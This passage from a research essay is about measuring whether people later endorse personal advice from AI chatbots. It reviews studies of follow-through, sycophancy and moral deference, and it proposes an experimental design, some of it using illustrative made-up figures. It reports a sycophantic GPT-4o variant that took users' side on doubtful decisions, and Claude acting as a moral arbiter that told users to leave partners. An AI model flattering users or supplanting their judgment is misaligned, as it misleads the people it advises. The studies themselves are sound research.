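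The advice-seeker is a better judge than an observer when the answer depends on facts or priorities that a letter can't easily convey, and when neither option would embarrass him. The brother is in roughly this position on the day he learns of the affair, because he knows his sister and has nothing to justify yet. If he keeps quiet for six months and then asks whether that was wrong, he still knows her better than any stranger does, but he now has a reason to prefer being told he was right. His approval of a reassuring reply would then be weaker evidence that the advice was good than it would have been on the first day.

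If the brother dislikes the husband and has also misread what he saw, neither his judgment nor the strangers' should get much weight. The strangers would be relying on the mistaken account in his letter, and his dislike would give him a motive not to look for the mistake.

### Rating the same advice twice

Researchers could learn from disagreements between advice-seekers and observers by having both rate the same advice. They would recruit people with real conflicts and assign each person advice that either took their side or opposed it. The advice-seeker and two groups of observers would then rate that advice. One group would read only the advice-seeker's letter, while the other could also ask the advice-seeker questions and read the answers before rating.

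The useful quantity is the bonus for siding with the advice-seeker, which is the average score of advice that supports him minus the average score of advice that opposes him. The results below are made up.

| Judge | Bonus for taking the advice-seeker's side |
|---|---|
| Observers who read only the letter | 0.1 |
| Observers who also read his answers | 0.3 |
| Advice-seekers | 0.6 |

The answers account for 0.2 of a point, which observers who read only the letter had missed. The other 0.3 could come from the advice-seekers' wish to be right, or from values that their answers didn't get across. (The answers may also be slanted, so even the 0.2 isn't necessarily all fact.)

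Researchers could separate advice-seekers' values from their wish to be right by having them also rate advice on someone else's similar conflict. Someone who puts loyalty above candour should do so in both cases. If someone approves of secrecy only when the secret is their own, their values explain their rating poorly.

Researchers could also follow up individual cases in which an advice-seeker likes an answer that observers reject, showing him the observers' objections and showing the observers his reply. If the observers change their minds, they were probably missing a fact, whereas an advice-seeker who changes his mind probably liked the answer because it flattered him. But either side may just be deferring to the other, and Railton warns of the related problem that giving people information to find out what they really want may change what they want. Researchers would therefore need a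 comparison group that rated the advice again without seeing any objections.

None of this includes the sister. But in many conflicts, researchers could also recruit the other person, with both people's consent, and ask them to rate the advice the first person received. The brother couldn't agree to this before deciding whether to tell her, but two flatmates arguing about rent could. If both flatmates rated the advice highly after reading each other's account, their ratings would show that people on both sides of the conflict approved of it, which a panel of strangers can't show.

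## What advice-seekers report weeks later

Advice-seekers who rate an answer on the spot have not yet acted on it or heard anyone object to it, so researchers have to follow up to learn whether they still accept it later. A few teams have followed up, or have kept people talking to a model for days or weeks, but they mostly asked about other things.

### Following the advice and feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 participants who were broadly representative of UK adults. Each participant chose health, career or relationships and answered questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem from their chosen area with GPT-4o, which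 had slightly different instructions for each group. The ninth, a comparison group, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby for the same length of time.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, since GPT-4o makes suggestions about hobbies too. Even among people who had called their problem very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice. (A second model screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced any that looked harmful, so these people saw slightly safer advice than ordinary users would.)

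The trial had no comparison group with the same problems but no adviser, so it can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. Someone whom GPT-4o told to talk to their partner may already have been planning to, and could then sincerely report following advice that changed nothing. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did include a group without an adviser, and advice made no significant difference to what people pledged, although participants rated GPT-5.5 as more convincing and more rational than human advisers. People who had an adviser also named an amount before the chat, and that amount accounts for about two thirds of the variation in their final pledges, by a calculation from the published statistics.

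Luettgau and colleagues also combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single measure of well-being. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who said they had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was the same in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were ready to make a change both followed the advice and felt better for other reasons.

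Neither of these measures is *reflective endorsement*. The brother might tell his sister about the affair because a model advised it, then decide a week later that the advice was bad. Or he might remain convinced that he should tell her but never find the courage. His well-being could also mislead. Telling her might make him unhappy for a month even though he still believes it was right, while keeping quiet might give him several pleasant weeks that he is later ashamed of. The measures still provide some evidence of endorsement. If almost everyone had ignored GPT-4o's advice, or felt miserable after taking it, it would be hard to believe that most of them endorsed it.

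The trial also compared what people thought of the advice on the first day with what they later said they had done. People who intended to follow the advice were more likely to report following it, and so were people who found it surprising. Beyond intention and surprise, ratings of the advice's safety, concreteness and value did not detectably improve the prediction. This may only mean that people who value a piece of advice also intend to follow it. But it suggests that researchers who want to know what advice-seekers will do should ask them what they intend to do, rather than how good the advice is.

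### Approval over repeated conversations

People might like an agreeable model less the more they use it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a three-week study of 1,400 American adults. They gave some people a version of GPT-4o that took the user's side, others a version that questioned the user's views, and others a neutral version with any validating language removed. A fourth group used no AI. The earlier experiments on agreement and apology lacked a neutral version for comparison.

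People in the first three groups had 12 conversations each. They chose from 16 topics that the researchers designed around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic version found their conversations more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. Their sense that the model understood them also grew.

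So approval of a flattering adviser doesn't simply wear off. But people rated each conversation just after it ended, so the 12 ratings don't show what they thought of the advice after reflection. The main article doesn't report whether people in the third week still stood by the advice they got in the first.

Users of the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. Ratings of single answers would not capture an effect like this, even if the advice-seekers gave them, because users could rate every conversation highly without connecting it to less enjoyable time with friends.

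In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. Some users can apparently distinguish liking an adviser from valuing its advice, and a single overall score does not capture that difference.

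Familiarity may raise ratings even without flattery. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to the earlier conversations for some people, a Gemini 3.1 Pro summary of a long personal questionnaire for others, and no prior information for the rest. As the days passed, people in all three groups found the chatbot more useful and said they were more willing to act on its advice, with willingness rising by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 of a point on a 7-point scale. Ratings rose even in the group whose chatbot started afresh each day, though for some of the other participants the chatbot may have improved as it learned more about them.

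Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they regretted sharing personal information with the chatbot, but not whether they regretted any of the advice. Personalisation made no significant difference to their answers.

### Regret in chat transcripts

People sometimes return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out, so transcripts might contain regret that surveys miss. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such regret in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. About 60 per cent used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

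To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how far the user had handed moral judgments over to the model, on a four-level scale from none to severe. A user who regularly says things like "tell me if I'm a good person" would count as moderate, and one who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" as severe. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and a model summarized each group. Opus's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

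Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers examined 7,883 moderate or severe cases more closely. In one group of severe cases, Claude acted as a moral arbiter of users' romantic relationships, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. It called partners manipulative or toxic and told users to leave them. Users kept asking questions such as "am I wrong" and seldom pushed back.

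The method identifies conversations in which a model's judgment *could* replace the user's, but it doesn't test whether that judgment was wrong. Some of the partners discussed in them may well have been abusive, and a woman who left one on Claude's advice might endorse it for the rest of her life.

To see what users thought at the time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which users left moral judgments to the chatbot got a thumbs up more often than average. The rate was well below average when the transcript contained signs that a user had adopted a judgment at odds with their own values. However, the second result partly follows from the method, because the classifier counted expressions of regret among those signs, and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give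 a thumbs up.

In the main sample, some users regretted sending a partner or relative a text that Claude had drafted. They came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The researchers found no comparable sign for moral judgments, but they warn against reading this as good news because they saw each conversation in isolation. A user who ends a marriage on a model's advice and regrets it a year later has little reason to reopen the old chat.

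Users may not come back whether they regret the advice or are glad they took it, so their silence doesn't show which they feel. Reported regret is also hard to interpret. Several of the messages ended in rejection or in the other person blocking the user, and people may regret a good message if it is badly received. There is also no comparison with messages that users wrote by themselves, which people regret too. Transcripts can show that approval sometimes turns into regret, but not how often.

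### A direct test

None of these five studies directly tests whether observers' approval predicts reflective endorsement. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues comes closest, because its participants brought their own problems and the researchers went back to them. It would also have needed observers to rate the advice, objections for the advice-seekers to consider, and a question about whether they still accepted it. A test with these features could run as follows:

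1. Recruit people who have a real decision to make in the next month or two and haven't yet acted. Ask each of them for a letter describing the problem, and record which way they lean and how sure they are.
2. Have a model write two answers to each letter that recommend different things, in the same style and at the same length. Remove answers that could do serious harm, and assign one of the remaining answers at random.
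3. Ask observers for their own verdict on the letter. Then have them give the answer a *blind rating*.
4. Ask the advice-seeker to rate the answer on the day it arrives.
5. A few days later, send the advice-seeker the strongest objections to the answer and any relevant facts that it left out. Allow at least another week for thinking.
6. Ask whether the advice-seeker still accepts the answer, if possible before they act on it. Ask again two months later.

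The last step can use, with little change, the questions that Akbulut and colleagues asked about sharing information. Participants could say whether accepting the advice was the right decision, whether they regret it, and whether they would accept it again.

Screening out harmful answers may be difficult. When Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and counsellors grade examples of advice for harm, agreement among the graders was only 0.11 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One professional's serious objection should therefore be enough to remove an answer. If only one answer to a letter remains, the researchers can't randomize and should exclude the letter.

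The objections need to be written as carefully as the advice. If the objections to speaking are better written than the objections to silence, the final verdicts will favour silence for the wrong reason. Some advice-seekers should receive no objections, to show how much people's views change with time alone.

### What observers' approval adds

The result to report is how much observers' approval improves a forecast of the advice-seeker's later verdict, beyond what style and *verdict match* already predict. Here verdict match can be the share of observers whose own verdict, given before they read the answer, agreed with the answer's. The calculation compares two forecasts:

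P₀ = σ(a₀ + b₀ · style + c₀ · match)

P₁ = σ(a₁ + b₁ · style + c₁ · match + d · approval)

Each P is the predicted chance that the advice-seeker will endorse the answer, and σ turns a total into a probability, as in the correction for style. Let E be 1 if the advice-seeker endorses the answer and 0 if not. A forecast's error is its Brier score, which is the average of (P − E)² over advice-seekers whose data the researchers didn't use to fit the formula. The gain from approval is the first forecast's Brier score minus the second's.

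In a made-up study of 400 advice-seekers, all the answers are alike in style. A "popular" answer is one whose verdict most observers already favoured. The last two columns give the share of advice-seekers who later endorse the answer, in two possible outcomes of the study.

| Answer's verdict | Observers' approval | Advice-seekers | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | High | 160 | 70% | 75% |
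| Popular | Low | 40 | 70% | 50% |
| Unpopular | High | 40 | 50% | 70% |
| Unpopular | Low | 160 | 50% | 45% |

In outcome A, advice-seekers endorse 66 per cent of the answers that observers liked and 54 per cent of the others. The difference disappears once popular and unpopular verdicts are separated, because observers liked popular verdicts and advice-seekers tended to share them. Observer approval therefore does not improve a prediction of endorsement based only on whether the verdict is popular.

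In outcome B, approval makes a difference of 25 percentage points whether or not the verdict is popular, yet the Brier score falls only from 0.23 to 0.22. Because the Brier score can improve so little even when approval is quite informative, researchers should also publish the difference in percentage points. With 400 people, that difference would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points, and a much smaller study could easily miss a useful effect.

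A second comparison should add the advice-seeker's initial leaning to both forecasts. In the donation experiment, the amounts people first named show how strongly a leaning can predict a final decision. If observers' approval doesn't improve the forecast once the leaning is included, the panel has mostly picked out advice that people already wanted to hear.

### Dropout

People who had a bad experience may be the least willing to answer a follow-up. If the brother's sister has stopped speaking to him, he may not want to fill in a survey about it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 per cent of the people assigned to an AI did not finish all 12 sessions. The rate was similar for the three versions of the model, which makes comparisons between them more trustworthy, but the people who left may still have felt differently about the advice from those who stayed.

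Suppose 60 of 400 advice-seekers drop out of a direct test, and 238 of the other 340 (70 per cent) endorse the advice. The endorsement rate among all 400 would be about 60 per cent if every dropout had rejected the advice, and about 75 per cent if every dropout had endorsed it. Researchers should publish this range. They can also narrow it by paying people well to return. Luettgau and colleagues raised their hourly rate from £12 to £18 for the second session and kept about 95 per cent of their participants. A final one-question message might bring back some of the rest.

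### Rationalising a choice already made

Once the brother has told his sister, he can't take it back, and he has a strong motive to believe he was right. His endorsement of the advice two months later may reflect that motive more than the quality of the advice. Asking him before he acts avoids this problem, so his verdict then should be the main result and the later one a supplement.

Random assignment gives a further check. Suppose 80 per cent of the people advised to speak up later endorse that advice, and so do 80 per cent of those advised to keep quiet. People may simply be defending whatever they did. The two options might also have been equally good, so researchers should look at those who never got to act, for instance because the sister found out by herself. If only 55 per cent of them endorse the advice they received, rationalisation becomes the more likely explanation. (The comparison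 is imperfect, since events and not the researchers decide who gets to act.)

Some people will rationalise their plan even before acting on it, because they have already told a friend about it. Asking them to judge the answer they did not receive as well as the one they did might make them a little less attached to the plan.

### Luck

Suppose 50 people in the brother's position follow the same advice and tell their sisters. Thirty of them have sisters who are grateful, and 27 of those 30 endorse the advice. The other 20 have sisters who are furious, and only eight of those 20 endorse it. Unless the letters contained hints, no observer could have predicted which sisters would be grateful and which would be furious.

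Over many cases, luck of this kind shouldn't bias estimates of how well observers tell good advice from bad, but it limits how well anyone can predict the later verdict. The advice-seeker's own first-day rating is a useful benchmark. If that rating also predicts the later verdict poorly, a low gain from observers' approval is only weak evidence against observers in particular.

Removing the effect of outcomes altogether would be a mistake, because some bad outcomes are foreseeable. A sister may be furious because she told her brother years ago that she would not want to hear such news from family, and the advice should have prompted him to consider that. Researchers can ask him separately whether he is glad about how things turned out and whether the advice was sound given what he knew, or could have found out, at the time. He may find it hard to separate the two judgments, which is another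 reason to ask him about the advice before he knows how she reacts.
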